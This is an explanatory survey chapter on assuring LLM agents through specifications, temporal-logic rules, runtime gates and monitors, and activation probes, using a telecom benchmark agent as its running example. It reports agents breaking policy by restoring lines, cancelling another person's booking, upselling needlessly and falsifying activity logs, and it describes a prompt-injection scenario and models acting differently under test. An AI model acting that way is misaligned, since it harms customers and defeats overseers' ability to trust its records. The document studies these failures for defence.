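# Layered Assurance of AI Agents: Intent Specification, Runtime Monitoring and Formal Verification

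## AI agents, assurance and the five layers of evidence

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can open a customer's account, send a payment request or switch a phone line back on, and the change happens before anyone reads the conversation. Layered assurance means gathering evidence about an agent from several sources, so that the people who build it or rely on it have stated reasons for expecting it to stay within bounds. The five sources are the written account of what people want from the agent, the internal workings of the model, the record of the agent's behaviour, the messages between agents, and mathematical proof.

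### From request to action

A customer-service agent for a phone company is a convenient example because its rules, its tools and many of its conversations are public. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built it as part of *τ²-Bench*, a test suite for conversational agents. The agent has thirteen tools for working on the company's database, seven that read from it and six that write to it. A second language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

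Suppose the customer writes that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The software around the model sends it the company's policy, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model produces text that must be either a message to the customer or a tool call. Say it produces a call to look up the customer by phone number. The model cannot carry out this call itself, so the software reads the text, runs the lookup and adds the result (a name, an account status, the identifiers of three phone lines) to the conversation. It then runs the model again on the longer conversation to get the next step. In one published run, the agent developed its plan as results came in. It asked the customer to turn off airplane mode, learned that there was still no signal, asked about the SIM card and had the customer reseat it, which fixed the fault.

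*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn) and assigns a type of check to each of the first four: input filters, plan verification, permission gates and sandboxes around the action, and diagnostics on the outcome. Logging covers every stage.

The ordinary software in the loop is the agent framework. A model only emits text, so every effect on the world goes through the framework. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, divide the framework into a scaffold that develops plans and proposes actions and a harness that controls the agent's information, tools, permissions and network connections. They describe a case in which the model chose an unacceptable method and no software blocked it. An Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking service did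 not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person at the front of the queue and could not restore it afterwards.

Evidence about an AI agent has to cover the whole deployment, which Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, defines as the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including users. A change to any of these may change the agent's behaviour, so applying earlier results to the changed deployment requires a new argument.

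### A rule and a breach

The phone company suspends a line when the customer has an overdue bill or the line's contract end date has passed. The policy allows the agent to lift a suspension once the customer has paid all overdue bills, unless the contract has ended. This exception is easy to get wrong because a customer who has just settled a debt expects the service back.

Huang describes a run in which the agent wrongly restored a suspended line. The agent had looked up the line and received a record with a contract end date of 31 January 2025; the date in the simulation was 25 February. After the customer paid an overdue bill, the agent restored service with a tool call at step 28. A few steps later, it transferred the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark gave the run full marks because its scoring for that task required only the transfer. The run was one of 30 such restorations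 among the 456 that Huang examined.

### Assurance and its vocabulary

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reserve the word "assurance" for cases where there are good reasons to believe that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so no more often than a very low stated rate, such as once in a million demands. A high benchmark score is not enough to meet this standard.

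Testing alone gives limited confidence that a system will keep working. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for as many hours again without failing is only about even. For an airliner, the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is around one in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take some 115,000 years. A phone agent doesn't need to be as reliable, but the same arithmetic applies, so a thousand conversations without a failure give roughly even odds that the next thousand will go as well. Anyone who wants more confidence needs to know something about how the system works and what surrounds it. An assurance case (or safety case) sets this out as a structured argument, with claims about the system, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning and assumptions that connect them.

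A specification is a statement of required or forbidden behaviour precise enough for a program to check. The rule "Don't restore lines with ended contracts" becomes a specification once somebody defines "restore" (the framework carries out a resume call) and "ended" (a lookup has returned a record with a past end date). The trace is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. A monitor is a program that reads the trace during or after the run and reports whether the agent broke a rule. A gate checks a tool call before it runs and can refuse it. A formal proof is a machine-checked argument that a property holds in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system. The proof applies to the real system only if the trusted base is also correct, meaning the unproved parts that the proof relies on, such as the code that connects the gate to the tools.

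Rules for agents are often about order, and temporal logic is a formal language for order. Three of its operators do most of the work. "Always" means at this step and every later one. "Eventually" means at this step or some later one. "Previously" means at this step or some earlier one. With G for "always", Huang writes the contract rule like this:

$G\ \forall \ell\ (e(\ell) \Rightarrow G\ \neg Exec(resume(\ell)))$

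In words: at every step and for every line ℓ, if a returned record shows an ended contract for ℓ, then from there on the framework never carries out a restoration of ℓ. With O for "previously", the same rule can look backwards:

$G\ \forall \ell\ (Exec(resume(\ell)) \Rightarrow \neg O\ e(\ell))$

In the backward-looking formula, whenever the framework restores a line, no earlier record has shown an ended contract for it. On a finished run, this formula always gives the same verdict as the forward-looking one. The forward-looking formula depends on steps that have not happened yet, while the backward-looking one needs only the history up to the call, so a gate can apply it when the call is made, as long as that history is still available. Some rules, such as "After every repair, eventually run a diagnostic", have no form that a gate can enforce, because refusing calls cannot make a missing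 call happen.

Both formulas use the contract date recorded in the database. If that record is out of date, an agent can satisfy both formulas and still restore a line whose contract has ended.

### Five questions about one agent

The layer of specified intent covers what people wanted. Its evidence consists of the policy text, the translation of that text into checkable rules, and any review of the translation. This evidence establishes what would count as a breach, but not whether the agent commits one.

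Evidence about model internals comes from the numerical activity inside the network as it processes text. At step 28 of the telecom run, a researcher might look in this activity for signs that the contract date still influenced the model's output. Such signs would help to determine whether the model had forgotten the date or disregarded it, which the trace cannot show. Huang reconstructs the reasons available to an agent from the text it has received, and states that this is not a claim about the model's internal beliefs.

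The runtime behaviour layer covers what the agent did. It is decisive for the telecom breach because the trace contains the record with the past date and, later, the resume call. Its weakness is that it depends on a reliable trace. Lu and Bengio write that, in an incident OpenAI reported in July 2026, agents under test developed ways to make an activity record show one computer command when they had run another.

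What did agents tell each other? Imagine that the phone company adds a billing agent, which sends the service agent a message that all bills are paid and the line may be resumed. The statement about the bills is true, and the contract never comes up. Each agent's own trace could look orderly. *Beyond Message Passing* separates the transmission of a message from its syntax and its meaning, and trouble of this kind sits in the meaning: *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) treats a shared understanding of goals and guarantees as something that agents need over and above a well-formed message. (That work also uses the word "layer", for a level of a communication protocol.)

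A formal proof establishes what must hold in every case covered by a mathematical model. It could show that the gate's logic refuses a restoration whenever the history contains an ended contract, for every possible conversation, including those that no tester would think of. The proof does not cover a call that reaches the database by another route, because that call is outside the model.

### Four strengths of claim

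The layers yield results of different strength, and Huang sorts these into four types.

An exact claim covers every run of a named deployment, under stated assumptions. For example, a gate on the resume tool supports the claim that nothing is restored after a contract is recorded as ended. The assumptions are that every relevant call goes through the gate, that the gate keeps the history it needs, and that the state it checks is still current when the call runs.

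A suite count is a record of what happened on a particular set of tests. It should include both the number of runs in which a rule applied and the number in which the agent broke it, because a rule that never applied also has no violations. For example, the telecom policy caps data top-ups at 2 gigabytes. In Huang's collection, 181 runs included a top-up and none exceeded the cap. Extending that result to future customers requires a further argument.

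A risk bound is an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the probability of a breach in a named population of conversations. If n independent conversations contain no breach, the 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about 0.3% for a thousand conversations. Four attempts at the same task are not independent, so counting them as four conversations makes the bound too low. Some methods instead estimate a lower bound on the risk, which cannot show that the risk is low.

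Everything else is descriptive. For example, if engineers tune a warning monitor on a set of runs and then report how many failures it catches in that same set, the figure may help them improve the monitor, but it does not show that a requirement will hold in future runs.

A strong claim about one deployment does not strengthen a weak claim about another. When Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations against a gate, the gate rejected all of them. Under the assumptions above, an exact claim for this rule therefore holds for the gated deployment, but the original deployment still has 30 breaches.

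### How published frameworks divide the work

Several groups have proposed layers or stages for the same job, and their divisions do not line up.

Kumar and Jha (2026) complain in *The Missing Layer* that every team fielding an agent builds its own audit format, policy language, monitoring and escalation path. They say any deployed oversight system must contain five layers. Legibility makes the agent's reasoning and actions observable. Specification puts what people want into a form that a machine can check. Mediation is the boundary between the agent and the things it can affect. Evaluation assesses whether the system behaves as intended, and escalation brings in a human when it does not. For the ended-contract rule, the five layers would be, in order, a searchable log of line lookups, the formula, the gate, a count of breaches and the transfer to a human colleague.

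Kumar and Jha then arrange existing kinds of work in a thirty-cell matrix that crosses the five layers with six concerns: alignment, robustness, adversarial defence, security, governance and accountability. The security column, for instance, holds records of data access, definitions of data boundaries, sandboxes, penetration tests and breach notices. They find only fragments in the specification row: written principles for training models under alignment, the authorisation language Cedar under security, and the policy language Rego under governance. They think this row matters most, because a gate needs rules for what to refuse and an evaluation needs a definition of what is acceptable. The argument is plausible, but it rests on their own reading of a set of systems. They have left a structured survey to a companion paper, and their prototype, for agents that load data warehouses, has no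 measured results yet.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) define each layer by when its checks take place. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before the robot observes anything, the user layer can reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours. Once the robot has an estimate of its current situation, the operational layer can block a room where a clinical procedure is under way. During movement, the functional layer can stop the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. The paper argues that at least three stages are necessary and leaves messages between agents as a fourth domain still to be added. On these definitions, the telecom rule belongs to two layers, because the prohibition is available from the start but the contract date only after a lookup. The functional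 layer is of little use in phone support.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, follow a safety property through a pipeline of specification, verification and enforcement. They classify separately whether checking happens before, during or after execution. *Agents as Software* (2026) similarly treats agents as programs to check before execution, monitor during it and improve afterwards. The pipeline clears up a common confusion over "runtime monitoring", a term many papers use both for programs that report a violation and for programs that step in. Dantas and colleagues count reporting as verification and stepping in as enforcement. Of the 38 studies in their survey, 15 concern verification, 10 enforcement and only 8 specification. These proportions are rough because a repeat search found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

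*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate stack for vehicles and robots, with pillars for construction, testing and verification above a runtime layer. The testing pillar supplies empirical evidence and the verification pillar supplies formal guarantees, so the divisions in this stack correspond closely to kinds of evidence.

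| Framework | Divisions | What a division is | Place of the ended-contract rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Jha | Legibility, specification, mediation, evaluation, escalation, each crossed with six concerns | A component of the deployed system | Formula in specification, gate in mediation, breach count in evaluation |
| Bensalem and colleagues | User, operational, functional | A moment, fixed by when the deciding information arrives | Prohibition in the user layer, contract date in the operational layer |
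| Dantas and colleagues | Specification, verification, enforcement | A step in a pipeline | Formula, then a check of the plan or trace, then refusal of the call |
| Zheng and colleagues | Construction, testing, verification, plus a runtime layer | A kind of engineering work and the evidence it yields | Test results, verified constraints, and a runtime check that applies them |

A system with "three layers" in one of these senses may have one or five in another, so the number is uninformative unless the sense is stated. The five layers of evidence cut across all four schemes. A gate, for example, is a single component, but the case for it draws on specified intent (whether the rule is right), behaviour (whether the calls went through the gate) and perhaps proof.

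### Geofences and Swiss cheese

Most of this is older than language-model agents. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) defines runtime verification as checking an execution against a specification. Developers have built tools for it first for robots (ROSMonitoring), then for chatbots (RV4Chatbot) and then for language-model agents (AgentSpec). Bloomfield and Rushby explain why engineers turned to it for systems with learned components. Traditional assurance has to show that a property holds in all circumstances, which requires a detailed understanding of how each component works, and nobody has that understanding of a large neural network. However, engineers can often check the property in the circumstances that arise and intervene when it fails.

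Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Machine learning flies the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The claim that the aircraft stays inside the permitted airspace therefore does not depend on the learned component. The Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues adopt for their runtime layer, similarly combines a high-performance controller with a monitor and a simpler, verified fallback controller. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the monitor has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning too.

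The telecom agent has rules of both kinds. Its restoration rule resembles the geofence, because comparing a contract date with today's date is as easy as reading a position. But the policy also bars the agent from giving "subjective recommendations", and a program that checks for those has to interpret language. It would probably need a language model, which would put it in the same position as the car's guard.

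The assurance of AI agents also inherits defence in depth, in which engineers place several imperfect barriers between a fault and a disaster. In the "Swiss cheese" picture, each barrier is a slice with holes, and an accident needs the holes to line up. If their failures are independent, two barriers that each fail once in ten thousand demands would fail together once in a hundred million. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence and no strong reason to believe it, since some situations are hard for every component at once. In the telecom case, two barriers could fail together because someone misread a single sentence of policy when turning it into a formula. A gate and a monitor built from that formula would let the same restorations through.

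## Specifying what an agent is meant to do

Gates and monitors depend on how well people turn what they want into a rule that a program can check. The word "intent" covers several things in this process, and any of them can differ from the others.

| Sense of "intent" | In the telecom case | How it comes apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A person's purpose: the outcome somebody wants | Working lines for customers who have paid and are under contract | A customer renewed this morning and the agent restores the line. This serves the purpose, but the database still shows the old end date, so the agent breaks the checkable rule. |
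| An instruction: a request in a message | "I've paid, please turn my line back on" | The agent does as the customer asks although the contract has ended, which breaks the policy. |
| An organisation's policy: its written text for staff and agents | Lift the suspension after payment, unless the contract has ended | Someone mistyped the end date. The agent follows the policy as written and refuses, which defeats the purpose. |
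| A checkable rule: a condition on recorded events | No resume call after a returned record shows an ended contract | The agent restores the line without ever looking up the contract. It satisfies the rule and breaks the policy. |
| The agent's own goal: the outcome its behaviour in fact tends towards | Perhaps a customer who leaves satisfied | The agent obeys the rule for a month because no customer with an ended contract calls. |

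Nobody writes down the agent's own goal. Developers influence it through training and prompts, and observers have to infer it. The restoration at step 28 is equally consistent with an agent whose behaviour tends towards pleasing the customer and with one that misread the policy.

### Writing intent down in parts

In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) proposes starting every task with an intent specification, a structured file with four sections. The objective section contains the agent's goals and measurable conditions for success. The constraint section lists forbidden or high-risk actions. The policy section contains ethical and domain rules, such as conditions on user consent. The verification section sets triggers for extra oversight, such as a threshold for cost or running time. For the phone company, the objective might be to fix the customer's fault, the constraint would be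 the ban on restoring lines with ended contracts, and a large refund might trigger extra oversight.

When an action sets off a trigger, the agent has to explain how its choice fits the goals in the file, and the system signs and stores the explanation. Separate checkers, some rules and some small models, compare the action log with the file throughout the run. Operators can change the agent's limits by editing the file, without retraining the model.

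Gupta's experiments use 150 test episodes to measure how quickly the checkers detect a violation. They treat the file as correct, so they don't test whether it captured what anyone wanted. The figures also need caution because the paper reports a false alarm rate of under 7% in its text and 9% in its table.

Writing a file like this requires deciding whose intent goes into it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) names three trusted sources. Organisational intent is company policy and legal obligation, role intent is the job the agent fills, and developer intent is the agent's configuration, including its system prompt and tools. When they conflict, organisational intent takes priority, followed by role intent and then developer intent. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. For example,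 the telecom agent may not restore a line against company policy, even if the developer's prompt tells it to resolve every complaint in one conversation.

Copty and colleagues leave user intent off the list of trusted sources because a user's request may be legitimate, mistaken or hostile. They evaluate the request against those sources instead. Some defences, such as the monitor AlignmentCheck, which they use for comparison, treat the user's original request as the authorised objective. The customer in the telecom breach had asked for the line back, so such a monitor would be unlikely to flag the breach. The right arrangement depends on the deployment. A phone company's customer has no say in the company's policy, whereas someone who runs a personal assistant is both the user and the organisation.

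A language model condenses the three sources into an "intent profile" that covers the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, conditions on its tools, limits on its data and prohibited behaviour. To test the profile, Copty and colleagues built 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents and had a model sort them into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse and attacks. They scored each class with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of actual cases it found, and averaged the four scores. The model scored 45% with the original policies and configuration in its prompt, and 79% with the profile instead. About half of the improvement came from innocent requests outside the agent's job, where the score rose from 8% to 76%.

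The profile adds no authority of its own, so the gain must come from how it arranges the boundaries. The model did better when someone had already spelled them out. However, Copty and colleagues used short synthetic texts in place of company policies, and real policies are longer and messier. They also do not assume that the trusted sources are complete or that the profile represents them correctly.

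### From a sentence to a formula

A profile is still prose. To get a verdict that does not depend on how a model interprets it, someone has to translate the sentence "Don't restore a line whose contract has ended" into logic, and each step of the translation involves a choice.

The first step is to specify the action. "Restore" could mean that the agent proposes a resume call or that the framework carries one out, which Huang writes as $Prop$ and $Exec$ respectively. If the rule uses $Prop$, an agent breaks it even when a gate refuses the call, whereas under $Exec$ a refused call doesn't break the rule. The company cares about lines that come back on, so the action is $Exec(resume(\ell))$.

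Next comes the condition. Let $e(\ell)$ be true at the step where a lookup returns a record with a past end date for line ℓ. The two parts combine into an implication:

$e(\ell) \Rightarrow \neg Exec(resume(\ell))$

The customer in the example has three lines. If the formula had a single proposition for "the contract has ended", one expired contract would block restoration of all three. The quantifier $\forall \ell$ makes each line's restoration depend on that line's own record.

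The last choice concerns time. A first attempt puts "always" in front:

$G\ \forall \ell\ (e(\ell) \Rightarrow \neg Exec(resume(\ell)))$

This is well-formed and it reads plausibly, but it is useless. It forbids a restoration only at the very step where the record comes back. A lookup result and a resume call occupy different steps of the trace, so no run can break it. All 30 forbidden restorations in Huang's collection would pass. The prohibition has to continue from the lookup onwards, which takes a second "always" inside the implication:

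$G\ \forall \ell\ (e(\ell) \Rightarrow G\ \neg Exec(resume(\ell)))$

In the run with the breach, $e(\ell)$ becomes true when the record with the January date arrives. The resume call then runs at step 28, so the formula is false.

Because of the inner "always", the formula forbids the restoration until the run ends, even if a colleague renews the contract during the conversation. This effect may be unintended. Whether the company wants it depends on the company's purpose, and cannot be determined from the original sentence.

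### What the record shows and what is true

The formula is about a record. Huang writes $e^{\star}(\ell)$ for the condition that the contract has actually ended, and notes that the two coincide only if records are fresh and available.

Replacing $e$ with $e^{\star}$ would express the policy better, but no monitor could then decide whether a run complies. Suppose two runs have identical logs, but in one the contract has ended and in the other the customer renewed it at a shop that has not yet updated the database. A monitor that works only from the log must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Huang proves more generally that a checker can be exact about a property only if the property never differs between two cases that the checker cannot tell apart. Better logic cannot remove this limit, so the company has to update its records faster or give the checker another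 source of information.

Availability causes a less obvious problem. If the agent never looks up the contract, $e(\ell)$ never becomes true and the agent may restore anything. To close the gap, the rule can demand positive evidence. Let $c(\ell)$ mean that a returned record shows a contract in force, and let O again stand for "previously":

$G\ \forall \ell\ (Exec(resume(\ell)) \Rightarrow O\ c(\ell))$

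Now a restoration without a lookup is a breach. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the same form to deny a protected call when no approval is on file. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database language in which any fact that cannot be derived counts as false. Missing information therefore permits the action under a "deny when ended" rule but blocks it under a "deny unless in force" rule. The company probably needs both telecom formulas, since a later lookup may contradict an earlier one.

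### Valid syntax, wrong meaning

Few people who write company policies can write such formulas, so developers increasingly have language models write them. The prompt typically contains the requirement, the permitted vocabulary and a few worked examples. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) adds a request for a short explanation that matches each phrase of the requirement to part of the formula, so that a reader can compare them. Enforcement systems such as Soteria and Agent-C then apply translated rules to running agents.

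The method is fast. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules at the operating-system level, an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes. But a rule can still fail as the telecom formula did, where a parser accepts it and a monitor runs it even though it doesn't mean what was intended.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) made this gap well known. The benchmark tests translation from English into PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists some objects, their starting state and a goal, and a conventional planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The dataset pairs 145,918 problems with English descriptions, all from three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions state every fact ("b2 is on b3"),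 while others summarise ("all blocks are in a single tower").

Many different PDDL files can express the same task, so the benchmark compares graphs rather than text. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds the facts that must hold whenever the goal does, and searches for a renaming of the objects that makes the two graphs match.

GPT-4o produced files that a parser accepted in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after further training on the dataset. A common error was adding object types missing from the supplied definitions, presumably because published versions of the same toy worlds often include them.

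Dantas and colleagues base their conclusion that specification is the bottleneck for agent safety largely on these two percentages, but newer models do better on this task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran 60 problems from the same benchmark through a loop in which a parser, a planner and a model acting as critic send errors back for repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% of the problems right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 100%. The models' first drafts were already right at least 93% of the time, so the high scores are mostly due to the models rather than the repairs.

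The same models rarely reproduced the reference file for problems with durations or quantities. GPT-5.5 did so 7% to 13% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 22% to 25% of the time. However, the test requires every listed fact and the optimisation target to match, so a faithful file written another way can fail.

Stacking blocks also differs from following a rule about order. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested translation into temporal logic in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 1,475 random formulas, put each into English in four ways and used a logic tool to check whether the model's translation back had the same meaning as the original. Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 68% of cases, and its success rate fell as formulas became longer and their temporal operators became more deeply nested. The largest formulas have 80 symbols and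 nine levels of nesting, whereas the telecom rule, for a single line, has six symbols and two levels. The average therefore probably understates how well a current model would translate the telecom rule.

In another respect, the average overstates how well models do, because the benchmark uses placeholders such as "prop1" and models don't have to connect words to the system's actual vocabulary. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) includes that task, and GPT-4o failed at it most of the time, mainly because it used propositions that did not match the context or did not exist. In the telecom case, a model might write a rule about "contract_expired" when the framework only reports an end date. If the monitor treats unknown propositions as false, the rule never applies and the monitor never reports a violation. GPT-4o is an old model, so its score is a poor guide to current ones, but this type of error is worth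 checking for.

| Study | Target | Model | Valid syntax | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Planning problems | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Planning problems, sample of 60 | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93–98% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Planning problems, sample of 60 | Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Random temporal formulas | Opus 4.7 | – | 68–69% |
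| Bayat and colleagues | Random temporal formulas | GPT-5.5 | – | 63–67% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Temporal formulas with a set vocabulary | GPT-4o | 67–78% | 8–15% |

Output that is forced to follow the grammar can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combined grammar constraints with retrieved examples for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The share of outputs with valid syntax rose from 10% to 92.8%, while the share with the correct meaning rose from 7.1% to about 40%.

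### Catching a wrong translation

Clarifying questions are the obvious remedy, since many requirements are ambiguous before a model processes them. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems that question the user, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, and a third that breaks a long requirement into simpler parts. They report that these methods reduce errors but do not say by how much, and they found no study with an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

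Bayat and colleagues roughly measured how much the English wording affects success. They reviewed the sentences on which every model had failed and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, and average success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The score could not have fallen, because they reviewed only sentences with no successes. The gain therefore estimates how much bad wording had lowered success, and the study did not test clarification with real users.

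Their own system also translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. This guards against gross errors, but for the telecom rule the user would have to notice the difference between "always, if a record shows an ended contract, the line is not restored" and "always, if a record shows an ended contract, then always the line is not restored". Trying both formulas on a handful of runs with known breaches would show which one is wrong.

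Finding omissions requires a different check. Huang's Skill Coverage method extracts rules as pairs of "when" and "shall" and stores the passage each one came from. A reviewer can then check the policy clause by clause for passages without a rule. Palumbo and colleagues also trace their rules to clauses, and they check both coverage and faithfulness. A coverage check alone would not have caught the bad telecom formula, because its clause did have a rule.

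The remaining option is for people to read the rules. In Huang's telecom work, a human audit of 20 extracted rules led to repairs in two. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules from the telecom, airline and retail policies, and reviewers corrected them by hand, then froze them for the whole experiment. Two of the 45 final rules are stricter than the policy text, and the paper counts the calls they block separately. At Huang's rate of one repair per ten rules, machine drafting is worthwhile but still needs a human audit, although 20 rules are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

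A second model is a cheaper reviewer, but the evidence is discouraging. Rosa and colleagues compared their critic with human judgement on 24 outputs and found agreement on 13. The critic accepted three translations that people judged unfaithful and rejected eight that they judged faithful. It was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, so a stronger critic may do better. Sometimes no better judge is available. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) relies on a model because its formulas lack the common vocabulary a program would need to test whether they are equivalent.

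### Was a specification the missing piece?

Kumar and Jha illustrate their claim about the missing layer with an invented incident. A financial firm's assistant reads client records, market data and a news feed. Beyond reading, it can only draft emails for a relationship manager to review. After four months without incident, an attacker publishes a news item with a paragraph asking AI assistants to recommend that the client wire money to a certain account. The assistant puts the recommendation into a draft, the busy manager sends it with small edits, and the money is gone before the daily review.

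By their account, the logs were complete, the assistant had no excess permissions, and the evaluation caught the problem, but too late. The firm had no written rule that news may inform a summary but "may not produce action-recommending content directed at the user". They say this constraint can be expressed and enforced.

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, can handle half of this requirement. It records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, and a short recursive rule marks everything downstream of an untrusted source. But nearly every client briefing draws on the untrusted news feed, so nearly every draft would be marked. The decision then depends entirely on whether the draft contains "action-recommending content", which a classifier or a person has to judge. "Clients with holdings in this sector may want to review them" is also a recommendation, and it may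 be exactly what the manager wanted.

Read literally, the proposed rule also does not cover the incident it was written for, because the assistant's user is the manager and the fraudulent advice was addressed to the client.

It would be easier to check a narrower rule that allows payment details in a draft only if they come from the firm's own client records. That rule would stop this attack, but not one that asks the client to call a phone number.

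Kumar and Jha are right that the firm needed a written rule, but it also needed a dependable way to recognise a recommendation, which its human reviewer had already failed to do. Kumar and Jha expect errors in specifications to persist, but argue that specifications let someone trace a failure to a particular rule and revise it.

They stretch the diagnosis further by applying it to models that behave differently under evaluation, where they say the missing specification is "behave consistently across contexts". Detecting a breach of this specification requires comparing several runs, and the comparison can be misleading if the model recognises tests.

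### Requirements that resist rules

A more basic objection is that complete rules can never capture some of what people want from an agent. Whether an answer was helpful depends on what the customer needed, and any list of helpful acts leaves some out and invites the agent to perform the listed acts without helping. Kumar and Jha's example specification for a clinical assistant has this weakness. It requires every dosing recommendation to cite at least one source from an approved collection, but a citation unrelated to the dose would meet that requirement.

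Fairness is also hard to specify because an agent can comply with every rule in each conversation and still be unfair across many of them. For example, the telecom agent might be quicker to offer refunds to customers who write fluent English. A company can set a statistical limit on the difference, but it must first decide which customers count as comparable, and people disagree about that in ways that logic can't settle.

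Published rule sets reflect these limits. *LEANGUARD* formalises only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. Success on the underlying benchmark requires more than this. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), it depends on assertions in ordinary language as well as on the final state of the database, and some required telecom steps take place on the customer's phone, where the agent cannot act.

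The alternative is to leave such requirements in prose. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model on written principles, 58 of them by Dantas and colleagues' count. Anyone can read and discuss these principles, but two of them may conflict, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them. A model can also judge conduct against a prose profile, as in Copty and colleagues' experiments, with the error rates already described. The restoration rule may still be worth writing, but a report of "no violations" covers only the requirements that somebody managed to formalise.

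Other requirements are missing because nobody has thought of them. In one of Huang's telecom runs, the agent read twice that the customer still had data left, told the customer so, and then sold a top-up that is justified only when the data has run out. The sale stayed within the 2-gigabyte cap. A rule against this is easy to write once someone has seen the run. Huang also describes a harder case, in which every fact an agent relies on is true but someone has selected the facts to mislead. The agent would pass every rule about permitted actions and every check for outdated facts. Huang leaves such cases undecided and treats them as places to look for new requirements. Until someone identifies a missing requirement, breaches of it are not counted as violations.

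### What a specification establishes alone

Some properties of a specification can be checked before any agent runs. Suppose the company adopts the rule "After payment, eventually restore the line" alongside the ban on restoring lines with ended contracts. If a customer pays after the agent has seen that the contract has expired, no sequence of actions satisfies both rules. A program can find this conflict from the formulas alone, and the company then has to decide which rule takes priority. A proof can also show that a whole policy has some broader property.

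These results concern the text of the rules. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Someone has to support that assumption with an audit, examples and knowledge of the business. A specification also provides no evidence about whether a particular agent follows the rules.

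## Evidence from inside the model

The contract rule identifies the restoration at step 28 of the telecom run as a breach but doesn't show why it happened. The model may have lost track of the contract's end date, confused it with the end date for another of the customer's three lines, or treated the payment as enough to permit the restoration. The cause determines which repair would work and which other breaches to expect.

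Internal evidence is information about how a model arrives at its output. One kind comes from reading the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Another comes from causal interventions, in which researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output. The third is written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or act. This text is also output, but people often use it as an account of the model's computation.

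### Training and testing a probe

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that takes them as its input. Suppose the phone company wants to know whether the model registers an ended contract when it is about to restore a line. Engineers collect conversations that have reached this point and label each one 1 if the contract has ended and 0 if it hasn't. They run the model on them and save the activations from one layer, where each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) has a vector $x_j$ of several thousand numbers. A linear probe gives the conversation a score:

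$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until conversations labelled 1 tend to score high and the others low. The model doesn't change. The engineers then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure errors on another with different kinds of prompt. Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

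Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't tell from it how many bad actions the probe will catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

More elaborate probes exist, but simple ones are hard to beat. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Apollo Research compared several types of probe in 2025 and found that logistic regression, the linear method above, was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text.

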